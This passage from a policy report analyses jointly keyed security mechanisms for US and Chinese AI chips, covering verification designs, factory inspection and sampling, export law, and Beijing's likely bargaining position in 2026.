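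A new design would take longer but might earn more trust. American and Chinese engineers would work on it together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure, because nobody can prove mathematically that a physical barrier is secure. They think existing designs may be good enough for the firmware and the processor's logic, which experts can check afterward.

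### Two processors that must agree

If the two sides can't agree on one design, they could use two processors. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which China and the United States, or the blocs they lead, each design and make a security processor to the same specification. All instructions pass through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. For example, if the American processor had a backdoor that approved a forged licence, the Chinese one would reject the licence and the device would lock.

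*CCxTrust* (2024), a design from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a partial precedent for relying on more than one root of trust. It combines the root of trust in a server's main processor with another in a separate security chip. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, considers the related problem of how companies with Intel or AMD servers could depend less on a root of trust that the processor's maker controls. But both are meant for cloud customers who don't want to rely on a single vendor, and protecting two states from each other is harder.

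The two-processor design prevents secret approvals but not sabotage. Either side could build its processor to give a wrong answer on a certain date, or on receiving a certain message, which would lock every chip at once. Devices could be designed to allow a limited set of uses after a mismatch instead of locking. That would reduce the damage, but it would also let a cheating owner get those uses without a licence.

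Matching outputs is also difficult because security processors use random numbers to generate keys and to prevent attackers from replaying old messages, so two uncompromised processors will often give different outputs. Engineers could design the system to compare only the processors' decisions, such as whether a licence is valid. Aarne and Petrie leave these details for later work. They also note that the circuit that compares the outputs would need an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps two nested enclosures, one built by each side.

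Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each side could build the enclosures that protect the other's chips. The United States would make the enclosures for chips in China, and China would make those for chips in the United States. Each side would want the enclosures it builds to be as strong as possible, because they are meant to stop its rival from tampering. Neither side would gain much from hiding a weakness in them, because its engineers would have no physical access to the chips.

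The same arrangement wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because it handles every instruction and can stop the chip, whereas an enclosure only has to keep people out. If the United States built the processors for Chinese chips, it could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to shut down China's data centres, perhaps remotely.

### What SMIC would have to make

The most secure option is probably to build the mechanism into the Ascend die, where it would be hardest for an attacker to remove. But this would require a new die design, and SMIC would have to make it on its most advanced lines, where yields are already poor. At its September 2026 conference, Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Production takes about five months, so SMIC is probably already making the 960DT's dies. The first Ascend that could realistically include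 the mechanism is therefore the 970, due in 2028. Chinese companies make about 1.1 million H100 equivalents a year, and each year of delay adds at least that much computing power without keys.

A separate security chip would be easier to make. It needs far fewer transistors than an AI chip, so SMIC or another foundry could produce it on an older process with good yields, without taking capacity from Ascend dies. A packaging company would mount it beside the Ascend's logic dies and memory. In the two-processor design, the American side would supply a second chip from its own foundry.

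A separate security chip is useful only if the Ascend can't run without it. Otherwise the packaging company could leave it out, or the owner could disconnect it. The Ascend would need a small circuit that stays locked until it receives a fresh signed message from the security chip. If Huawei could put this check in the jointly signed startup firmware, it might not have to change the die.

A chip made on an older process would also be too slow for some of the flexHEG's functions. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to see everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, which is an enormous amount of data in a large cluster. A simple security chip could check firmware, sign attestations and enforce licences, but it probably couldn't inspect all the traffic between hundreds of Ascends to work out how large a training run was.

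The extra hardware would make chips more expensive, but probably not by enough to rule it out. For example, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. On a 950DT at $37,000, that would be an increase from $1,850 to $3,700. If the same percentages applied to all $12 billion that Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026, the total cost of security would rise from $600 million to $1.2 billion.

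Packaging failures would add to this. If mounting the extra chip ruined one package in a hundred, Huawei would lose about 15,000 of its 1.5 million chips a year, along with the scarce memory in some of them.

Older chips could get external protection instead. Aarne and Petrie expect that after a census of existing chips, owners could send some of them back for retrofitting. Petrie and colleagues say that several AI chips could share one enclosure and one guarantee processor. If each enclosure held eight chips, Huawei's 2026 output would need about 190,000 enclosures. But technicians would have to open an enclosure to replace a failed part, and each opening would need witnesses.

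### Oversight of the factories

A good design doesn't help if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose several checks on production, mostly for the guarantee processor:

- Both sides keep observers and cameras at every facility in the process.
- The factory's machines are locked to the approved design, and changing it takes authorisation from an international body.
- Someone other than the manufacturer tests every chip, and chance decides which testing site each chip goes to.
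- Chips travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.
- Inspectors take a small random sample of finished devices and examine them thoroughly, cutting some of them open.
- Customers receive randomly chosen devices, so a cheat can't arrange to buy a compromised batch.

Cheating would require defeating several of these checks at once. For instance, someone who had secretly altered a batch of chips would also have to control the site that tested it, without knowing in advance which site that would be. Aarne and Petrie also want the oversight procedures made public and outsiders, including intelligence agencies, paid to try to break them.

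A separate security chip would make this oversight much less intrusive. American observers could watch the older production line where SMIC makes the security chip and the plant where the packaging company attaches it to the Ascend. They wouldn't need to watch the advanced lines that make Ascend dies, where they might learn how SMIC gets 5 nm-class results from older machines. The security chip's larger features would also be easier to photograph and compare with the approved design.

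### How many altered chips would sampling catch?

Suppose someone slips n altered devices into a year's production, and inspectors examine each device with probability p. Each altered device escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and inspectors catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie use the same formula but mistakenly describe it as the chance that none is sampled.

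Their example is a sampling rate of one in a thousand. At 1.5 million chips a year, inspectors would examine 1,500 of them.

| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one at p = 1/1,000 | At p = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 630 | 47% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Whether these odds are good enough depends on the size of the training run the regime is meant to prevent. About 630 Ascend 950s (320 H100e) could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed cap, in 90 days. A state that altered only that many chips would have a slightly better than even chance of escaping detection. A run the size of Grok 4's would need more than 300,000 altered chips, and inspectors would be practically certain to find at least one of them.

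Sampling one chip in a hundred would make even the smaller scheme very risky, and would mean examining 15,000 chips a year. If those were all 950DTs and inspectors destroyed every one, the loss would be about $555 million, or nearly 5% of Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips. The actual cost would be lower, because many tests leave a chip intact and Aarne and Petrie would reserve the most expensive imaging for part of the sample.

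The formula holds only if inspectors always recognise an altered chip they examine. If they notice the alteration only half the time, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 at the lower sampling rate drops from 63% to 39%. A change to a few transistors among billions is easy to miss, which is another reason to put the mechanism in a small, simple chip.

The sample must also be random, so neither government should choose it alone. They could choose it together if each picked a secret number and published its hash. After the factory had registered every chip's serial number, both would reveal their numbers, and a formula would combine them to select the chips. Neither government could change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number would not match the published hash.

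### Dies that never reach the inspectors

Sampling works only on chips that the factory declares, so it cannot catch chips made on a secret line or dies removed before anyone counts them.

Very few wafers would be enough to break a low cap. The 630 Ascend 950s in the example contain 1,260 logic dies, which would take about 45 wafers at roughly 140 dies per wafer and a yield of 20%. SMIC's lines at 7 nm and below process about that many wafers in half an hour. The chips also wouldn't need any HBM if Huawei built them as 950PRs.

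Low yields would make it easier to hide dies, because a factory could record working dies as scrap. At a 20% yield, SMIC has to print about 10.7 million dies to get the 2.14 million that Huawei needs for its 950s this year. If the true yield were 22% and the factory reported 20%, it could divert 214,000 working dies. That is enough for 107,000 Ascend 950s, or about 55,000 H100e.

Inspectors would therefore have to count wafers and watch the tests that sort good dies from bad. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed flexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and the same rule could apply to failed Ascend dies. But these inspections would put American observers in the advanced factories, which the use of a separate security chip was supposed to avoid.

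If Anyone Builds It, a website that has published a model AI treaty, suggests monitoring HBM production, logic dies and packaging. It argues that the supply chain is narrow enough to make this fairly easy, but the argument refers to NVIDIA and TSMC. It also proposes identifying AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM, a criterion that would probably miss the 950PR.

Large secret lines should be easier to find. Making enough 950s for a run like Grok 4's would take about 22,000 wafers, so a hidden line processing 2,000 wafers a month would need 11 months. It would also need lithography machines, a lot of electricity and hundreds of trained staff. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chipmaking equipment as well as factories, so inspectors can check that each machine is where its owner says it is. They expect intelligence agencies to look for the rest.

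### The disputed Huawei factory network

Huawei has already been accused of hiding some of its chipmaking. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association had warned its members about a secret network of Huawei factories. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more under other companies' names, with about $30 billion in state support. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted trade with several chip companies it linked to Huawei, including the memory maker SwaySure.

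The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Huawei was running a new factory in Shenzhen, and that SwaySure and the equipment maker SiCarrier were running two others nearby. People in the industry told the newspaper that Huawei had supported both companies, but Huawei denied any link with them.

The dispute is mainly about who controls these factories. Their existence is less disputed, since satellites can photograph the buildings and some of the companies are publicly known. Control matters because an agreement that covered only factories owned by Huawei or SMIC would let a formally independent company make Ascend dies outside it. A safer agreement would cover every factory capable of making advanced logic chips, whoever owns it.

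### What American law would allow

US export controls would restrict how American companies and officials could work with Huawei and SMIC on a joint mechanism. The Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so American companies need a licence to send either of them goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. The department's policy is generally to refuse licences for equipment that SMIC would need to make chips at 10 nm or below.

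Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have also needed a licence to help develop or produce chips at Chinese factories that make advanced logic, even if they bring no American technology. An American engineer who helped SMIC add a security circuit to an Ascend die would probably need one. Work on a separate chip at an older factory would raise fewer problems, although SMIC's place on the Entity List would still restrict what the engineer could share.

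An open-source design would avoid some of these restrictions, because US export rules mostly don't apply to technology that anyone can freely download. American and Chinese engineers could publish their contributions to a shared design, and Huawei could then use it without an American licence. Private advice on how to manufacture it would still face restrictions.

The Commerce Department could remove most of these barriers by granting licences or changing its rules. But from December 2027, a 2022 law will restrict federal agencies' purchases of electronics that contain SMIC's chips. If NVIDIA's products also used the two-processor design, and SMIC made the Chinese processor, the US government might be unable to buy those products unless it issued a waiver or Congress changed the law.

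## Would Beijing accept joint keys in its own chips?

Beijing would probably refuse joint keys that could switch off Chinese chips, but it might accept a weaker version in which some chips only report what they do. The Chinese government does not seem to have taken a public position on joint keys, so the best evidence for this inference is its conduct in related matters, such as security disputes over American chips, arms control and its 2026 AI talks with Washington.

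Beijing might accept joint keys more readily in imported chips than in Chinese ones. NVIDIA alone signs the firmware in its chips, so a joint key would give Beijing a say over them that it now lacks. Huawei presumably signs the firmware in its Ascend chips, and adding a joint key to those would give Washington a new say over Chinese hardware.

### The H20 backdoor dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a study of the Chip Security Act by the Washington think tank CSIS, the regulators' case consists of claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. The CAC does not appear to have published any technical evidence. The summons came two months after US lawmakers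 introduced the Chip Security Act and weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume.

NVIDIA denied that the H20 had any backdoor and published its wider statement against kill switches a few days later. But in August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip designed for China.

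Beijing may have been genuinely worried. Chinese authorities had raised similar concerns before. In 2023, the CAC told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron. In 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China, which later issued the security standard for AI chips, called for an official review of Intel's products. It objected partly to Intel's Management Engine, a small processor that runs independently of the main one. A flexHEG's guarantee processor would have even more power over the chip beside it.

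The regulators may instead have wanted a reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. The timing fits, because the H20 had just become available again. Beijing has also since held back H200 imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking requirements as American overreach and as proof that China needs its own technology.

If the fear was genuine, engineers designing joint keys could address it, for example by letting Chinese experts inspect the design. If it was mainly a pretext, better engineering wouldn't help. Both motives were probably present, and the dispute doesn't show which was stronger.

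A second signature would address only part of the complaint. It would stop Washington from sending a shutdown order through the official mechanism without Beijing's consent, but the CAC was asking about hidden functions, which would bypass that mechanism. By 2026 Chinese officials could also point to more evidence that tracking is practical, including NVIDIA's own Fleet Intelligence software.

### What Chinese scholars object to

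In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao criticise a draft US rule that would have made anyone in the world buying chips in bulk seek American approval. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026. Buyers of more than about 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips would probably have needed prior approval, and Yao and Li think they would have had to disclose their data centre's purpose, its tenants and even the design of the models running there.

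Yao and Li object to location verification because it would let US regulators trace the servers of even small research institutions in Europe or Asia. They object more strongly to on-site checks by American officials, which they say would challenge the host country's sovereignty and data security and, in effect, turn a data centre on its soil into an American "enclave".

They also doubt that tracking would work, since a chip's location does not reveal who is using it over the internet. Some American critics agree. CSIS reports their argument that a chip in Singapore might serve either a US university or a Chinese military contractor.

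Much of this criticism is about asymmetry. Yao and Li describe the proposed review as "largely one-way", because foreign operators would have to open their records to Washington without getting similar access in return. A joint key regime could address this by giving Chinese officials the same information about data centres in Virginia that American officials got about those in Inner Mongolia, though it wouldn't remove the objection to foreign inspectors. Yao and Li were writing about American chips in other countries, so they might object more strongly to a regime that covered Ascends.

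### Why Beijing might refuse

The most serious objection is that Washington could disable Chinese computing by refusing to renew operating licences. Beijing would have to assume that this could happen at the worst moment, such as during a crisis over Taiwan. *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. Beijing has already seen Washington cut Huawei off from American suppliers and from TSMC.

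Even American allies worry about US control over equipment they buy. According to CSIS, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because its embedded software could give the United States some control over it. China would have much more reason to worry about an American key in its main AI chips.

Joint keys would also give inspectors details of China's chip production. Outside estimates of how many AI chips China made in 2025 differ at least fourfold. Signed statements from every Ascend chip would replace these guesses with a count. Factory inspections would add SMIC's yields and capacity, from which American officials could work out where the next export control would hurt most.

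Inspections could also expose smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that a quarter of the Ascend 950DTs made in 2026 contain smuggled foreign memory. Inspectors who cut open a random sample could identify the maker of each memory stack and perhaps trace how it reached China. Huawei would then be giving the US government evidence that its own suppliers broke US export controls. Beijing could ask for an amnesty or for memory to be excluded from the inspections, but Washington would find both hard to accept.

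Finally, an American key would defeat much of the purpose of making chips at home. China has spent heavily on its chip industry so that no foreign government can decide how much computing it has. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese state media and commentators that further US curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. An Ascend chip that needed Washington's signature would not provide that independence, and it would be harder to sell abroad to buyers who want to avoid American control.

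### What arms control suggests

China has accepted foreign inspections before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and lets international inspectors visit declared chemical plants. It also has an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that lets it choose which civilian nuclear facilities to open to inspection, while its military nuclear sites remain closed.

China has refused to join talks with the United States and Russia on limiting nuclear arsenals because its own arsenal is much smaller. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would happily join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

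China is similarly far behind in AI computing and trying to catch up, so it would probably again resist a deal that preserved the American lead. There is a precedent for inspections at civilian sites chosen by Beijing, but not for giving the United States the power to shut those sites down. The chemical and nuclear inspectors also work for international bodies, which Beijing might find easier to accept than American officials.

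### Why Beijing might accept

An equal limit on chip production would restrict the United States far more than China. Suppose each side agreed to make no more than one million H100e a year. Chinese makers would have to cut their 2026 output by about 100,000 H100e, and NVIDIA alone would have to cut its by 22 million. Beijing could present this as the United States coming down to China's level.

For the same reason, Washington is unlikely to offer it. A ratio is more plausible. At 2026 levels, one to four would let Chinese makers increase output about fivefold before they reached the limit. Beijing might be comfortable with that for several years, but it would still be agreeing to stay behind.

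A two-of-two scheme would also give Beijing a veto over the rules. American developers could not raise an agreed limit on training runs without China's consent, and no other arrangement now gives China that kind of influence over American AI. The veto would matter more to Beijing if AI were advancing so fast that the United States might otherwise gain a permanent lead.

China also has its own reasons to fear advanced AI. Its national AI safety framework of September 2025 lists among the risks loss of human control and help in making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But if Beijing only wanted to restrain Chinese developers, it could use a key it held alone. It would need a joint key only to restrain American developers or to prove its own restraint to Washington.

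Whether all this outweighs the risks depends on what Beijing expects to happen if it refuses. In Aarne and Petrie's game, cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and an open race is worth about 0.4 to China if it has a 30% chance of winning. Let c be the harm to Beijing from having keys in its own chips, including exposed secrets and the risk of a shutdown. Accepting the keys is worth 1 − c, so if the only alternative is a race, Beijing should accept whenever c is below about 0.6.

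But if Washington would settle for keys in American chips alone, Beijing could refuse to key its own and still get at least 1. Even a small c would then be enough to make it refuse. The numbers are illustrative, and the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Beijing has little reason to key its own chips unless Washington makes this a condition of keying American ones.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

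Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. No official Chinese statement on the three summits listed chip controls or verification among the results.

AI barely featured in the first accounts of the Beijing summit. Wang Yi discussed the summit's outcomes at length on 15 May without mentioning AI or chips. Four days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held their first such dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University notes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*.

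The Washington summit produced the clearest commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House used almost the same words but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Neither government's AI passage mentions chips or verification. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

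Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is probably the closest either government has come to discussing verification. But sharing test methods doesn't let either side check whether the other is using them.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump, who told NBC after meeting Xi on 19 November that both leaders thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), doesn't use the phrase. In it, Xi calls for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human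 control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could include AI but need not.

The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's remark about human control is consistent with this, but the Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions.

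Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disagreements that remained.

The refusal might also come from Washington. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI. A regime that let Beijing veto changes to American chips would be a much larger concession than those they were rejecting.

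Still, the summits gave the two governments a place to raise the subject. Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. The incident channel might even create demand for verification, since signed records from keyed chips could make a warning more credible.

### Four versions of the regime

Beijing's answer would depend on what the keys could do and which chips contained them. The judgements in the last column are inferences from the evidence above and assume that the United States accepts the same terms for its own chips.

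| Version | Could Washington stop Chinese computing? | What would China reveal? | Would Beijing accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint keys in exported American chips only | No, because stopping a chip would take both signatures or a lapsed licence, and Ascends would be exempt | Where the imported chips are and how their owners use them | Plausible |
| Attestation only, in all new Ascends | No | How many Ascends exist and what firmware they run | Possible, but military chips would be a problem |
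| Joint keys in declared data centres only | Only at the declared sites, and only if the keys enforce rules | The computing at those sites | Possible for civilian sites, especially with attestation only |
| Full enforcement in all new Ascends | Yes, by refusing to renew licences | Nearly all of China's AI computing, and much about its chip factories | Very unlikely |

Putting keys only in exported chips would require the fewest concessions from Beijing, because Ascend chips would be unaffected and Beijing would gain a veto over shutdown orders for hardware that NVIDIA now controls. China also buys few of these chips. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200. After the H20 dispute, Beijing would probably insist on examining NVIDIA's design first. But this version would leave most of China's new computing power uncovered, because Chinese chips would have no keys.

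Attestation would remove the fear of a shutdown, because the chips would report on themselves but keep running regardless of how Washington reacted. Cryptography could limit what they revealed about training runs, but Beijing would still have to account for all its Ascend chips, including any that its armed forces or intelligence services use. The United States would have the same problem with its military chips, so both governments would probably want exemptions.

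Limiting the keys to declared data centres would provide those exemptions and resemble China's agreement with the nuclear agency. Huawei's Horinger data centre might be a candidate, since outsiders already monitor it by satellite. Its computing power equals about 7% of what Chinese chipmakers produce in a year. A few dozen sites of that size could cover a large share of China's computing power. However, a developer could still exceed the strictest proposed cap on training runs with a small cluster elsewhere.

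Longer licences could make full enforcement less alarming to Beijing. If the two governments issued one-year licences and replaced them every quarter, Chinese chips would keep running for at least nine months after Washington refused to renew their licences. But at their present rate, Chinese makers could produce about 800,000 H100e of unkeyed chips in that time. A longer grace period would reassure Beijing more but make the keys less useful to Washington.

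Beijing therefore seems most likely to accept joint keys in its own chips if they are used for attestation without licences, and only at civilian data centres that each side has declared. The two governments could try this on one cluster in each country before deciding on anything larger. A Chinese proposal to put verification on the agenda of the AI dialogue would be a first sign of Beijing's interest.

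## How does falling reliance on NVIDIA shift bargaining leverage?

A government that loses little when talks fail can hold out for better terms. As China makes more of its own AI chips, it loses less by going without American ones, so Washington finds it harder to make joint keys a condition of sale. But American keys can't reach Chinese chips, so Washington also has more to gain from an agreement that covers them.

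So far, China depends on American chips more than NVIDIA's shrinking market share suggests. Chinese companies rent large numbers of them in other countries, and Beijing is keeping out H200s that those companies want to buy.

### What each side gets without a deal

Economists still use a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the surplus the deal creates. If a deal is worth T in total, and without one the United States would get U and China would get C, the American share is U + (T − U − C)/2.

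The numbers in this table are only illustrative, with T set at 100.

| Situation | U | C | Surplus | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| China does better without a deal | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| China does better without a deal and the US does worse | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| China does very well without a deal | 30 | 75 | None | No deal | No deal |

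When C rises from 10 to 30, China's share rises by 10 points, even though the deal is worth no more than before. If C goes above 70 while U stays at 30, the two sides together have more than 100 without a deal, so no deal can make both better off.

The formula simplifies to (T + U − C)/2, so the split depends on the difference between U and C. A threat that would take 10 points from each side makes failure worse for both but leaves the split at 60 to 40. A government can improve its terms only with a threat that would hurt the other side more than itself.

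The rule assumes that both sides are equally patient and know each other's payoffs. In practice, each government has to guess how well the other could manage without a deal, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well it could manage itself.

NVIDIA's market share is a poor measure of C. If Chinese companies buy fewer NVIDIA chips because Huawei's have become good enough, C has risen. But if they buy fewer because the US or Chinese government has stopped them, they are worse off, and C may not have changed.

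### Selling keyed chips and trading keys

In a sales bargain, Washington lets China buy or rent American chips, and in return China accepts joint keys in them. In a reciprocal bargain, each country puts joint keys in the chips it makes.

Growing Chinese production weakens Washington's bargaining position when it offers to sell China chips. Suppose Washington offers keyed chips totaling 1 million H100e a year. Chinese makers will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, so the offer would nearly double China's new supply. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei alone makes at least 12 million H100e in 2030, and the same offer would add only about 8%. Washington would then have to offer about 11 million H100e to increase supply by the same proportion as in 2026.

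In the reciprocal bargain, growing Chinese production makes an agreement more valuable to Washington, because more of the world's computing power is beyond the keys' reach without one. The third row of the table shows how this could work. The United States gains 35 points from signing, up from 30 at the starting point, but ends up with 45 instead of 60. A stronger Huawei therefore gives Washington more reason to sign, but also gives Beijing more power to set the terms.

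Washington could also combine the two bargains by offering American chips in exchange for keys in Ascends. Beijing would demand much more in return, because it would be accepting American influence over its own chips as well as the imported ones.

### How far has China's reliance fallen?

Beijing has been steering buyers away from NVIDIA for more than a year. In 2025, it warned companies against buying the H20. That December, the Financial Times reported that Beijing had since added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list for the first time. The list guides purchases by government bodies and state-owned companies.

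The pressure then spread to private buyers. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) describe reports that Beijing was approving some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio, presumably 70% Chinese. Officials also reportedly told companies to buy foreign chips only when strictly necessary.

Beijing is also drafting a five-year plan for a national network of data centres that would require 80% Chinese technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). If the same rule applied to every AI chip sold in China, foreign makers could have at most 20% of the market. Bernstein and TrendForce already expect them to have about that share this year, so the rule would mainly stop them from regaining market share.

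Companies' own plans are less drastic. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. The executives expected Chinese chips to rise from 30% to 46% of their companies' spending on AI accelerators within a year, leaving more than half for foreign chips.

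NVIDIA has largely given up on the Chinese market for now. Jensen Huang acknowledged this summer that the United States had lost its edge there and that Chinese competitors had become "giants", according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*. In November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said NVIDIA was "no longer shipping" China its licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

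NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 at $30,000 each. 黃 (2026) calculates in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* that this was much more than in the previous quarter but only 2.1% of the company's revenue. Before export controls, China provided 20% to 25% of NVIDIA's revenue, according to McGuire. Beijing can therefore no longer put much pressure on NVIDIA by closing its market.

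But Chinese companies still want American chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of these companies' AI computing power. It also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Before the November rule on remote access, the institute expected Chinese firms' overseas computing to grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase alone would have been more than Chinese makers will produce in 2026.

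The reaction to the rule shows how much these companies depend on rented chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans. According to Kok and colleagues, bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for NVIDIA chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

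These companies can't simply switch to Huawei. DeepSeek and other buyers are waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to an analyst at the investment bank Maybank. Training on Huawei's Ascend chips is also still difficult. Lau expects all Chinese companies to come to rely on domestic chips, but only "over the longer run", as quoted in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

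### Why is Beijing refusing chips that its companies want?

Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland in large numbers. Together they have more than half as much computing power as the chips Chinese makers will produce this year. The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts, since that many chips would cost about $18 billion and NVIDIA reported less than $3.5 billion in H200 sales to China over the two quarters to October. NVIDIA may have counted some of the chips as sales to server makers in other countries, or Reuters' figure may be too high.

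In December 2025, McGuire wrote that Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The only other explanation McGuire considered was that Beijing didn't understand how short of computing power its companies were.

Events since then have only partly supported this. Washington approved the better H200, but Beijing held most of those back too. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, or may be willing to accept a shortage now to build up Huawei. Tang and Tran lean towards the second explanation, and think the imports Beijing does allow may serve as a "temporary bridge" until Chinese production grows.

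Washington can hardly demand keys in return for H200s when Beijing rejects most of them even without that condition. It would have to offer something Beijing wants more. Blackwell chips might qualify, but Congress may soon ban their sale to China. Rented computing is another possibility, because the chips stay outside China and compete less directly with Huawei's for space in Chinese data centres.

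### Do export controls create leverage or use it up?

McGuire argues that export controls are working and should stay, because the gap between the best US and Chinese chips is growing. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its main constraint. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, which McGuire attributes mainly to China's shortage of chips.

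Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that smugglers get around the controls, that developers such as DeepSeek get more out of the chips they have, and that a country can benefit from spreading AI through its economy without having the largest models. It also says Washington changes its policy too often for allies to plan around it.

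American developers can use more efficient methods too, which weakens the argument about efficiency. If both sides learn to do twice as much with each chip, the one with more chips keeps its relative lead. Efficiency does undermine a fixed cap on training runs, though, because a developer could build a more capable model without exceeding the cap.

Tang and Tran's argument bears more directly on joint keys. They say each new condition on American chips gives China another reason to use its own, so conditions can shorten the period in which China depends on American chips enough for Washington to impose them.

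Both sides could be right. Controls can widen the American lead, which raises U, the American payoff without a deal, but they can also push Chinese companies towards Huawei, which makes future chip sales less valuable in a negotiation. McGuire's evidence is stronger on the size of the gap. The recent history of the H200 gives more support to Tang and Tran on substitution, because Beijing kept promoting Chinese chips even after Washington loosened the rules. But it also suggests that substitution would have continued with or without new conditions.

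Controls also give Washington something to trade only if it is willing to lift them. If Congress bans a chip by law, the administration can't offer it in return for keys. If Washington often reverses its decisions, Beijing has little reason to accept keys that last for years in return for supplies that might stop in months. The November rule on rented chips came only ten months after Washington opened the way for H200 sales. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the rule went against agreements between the two leaders.

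### Would keyed chips lose sales?

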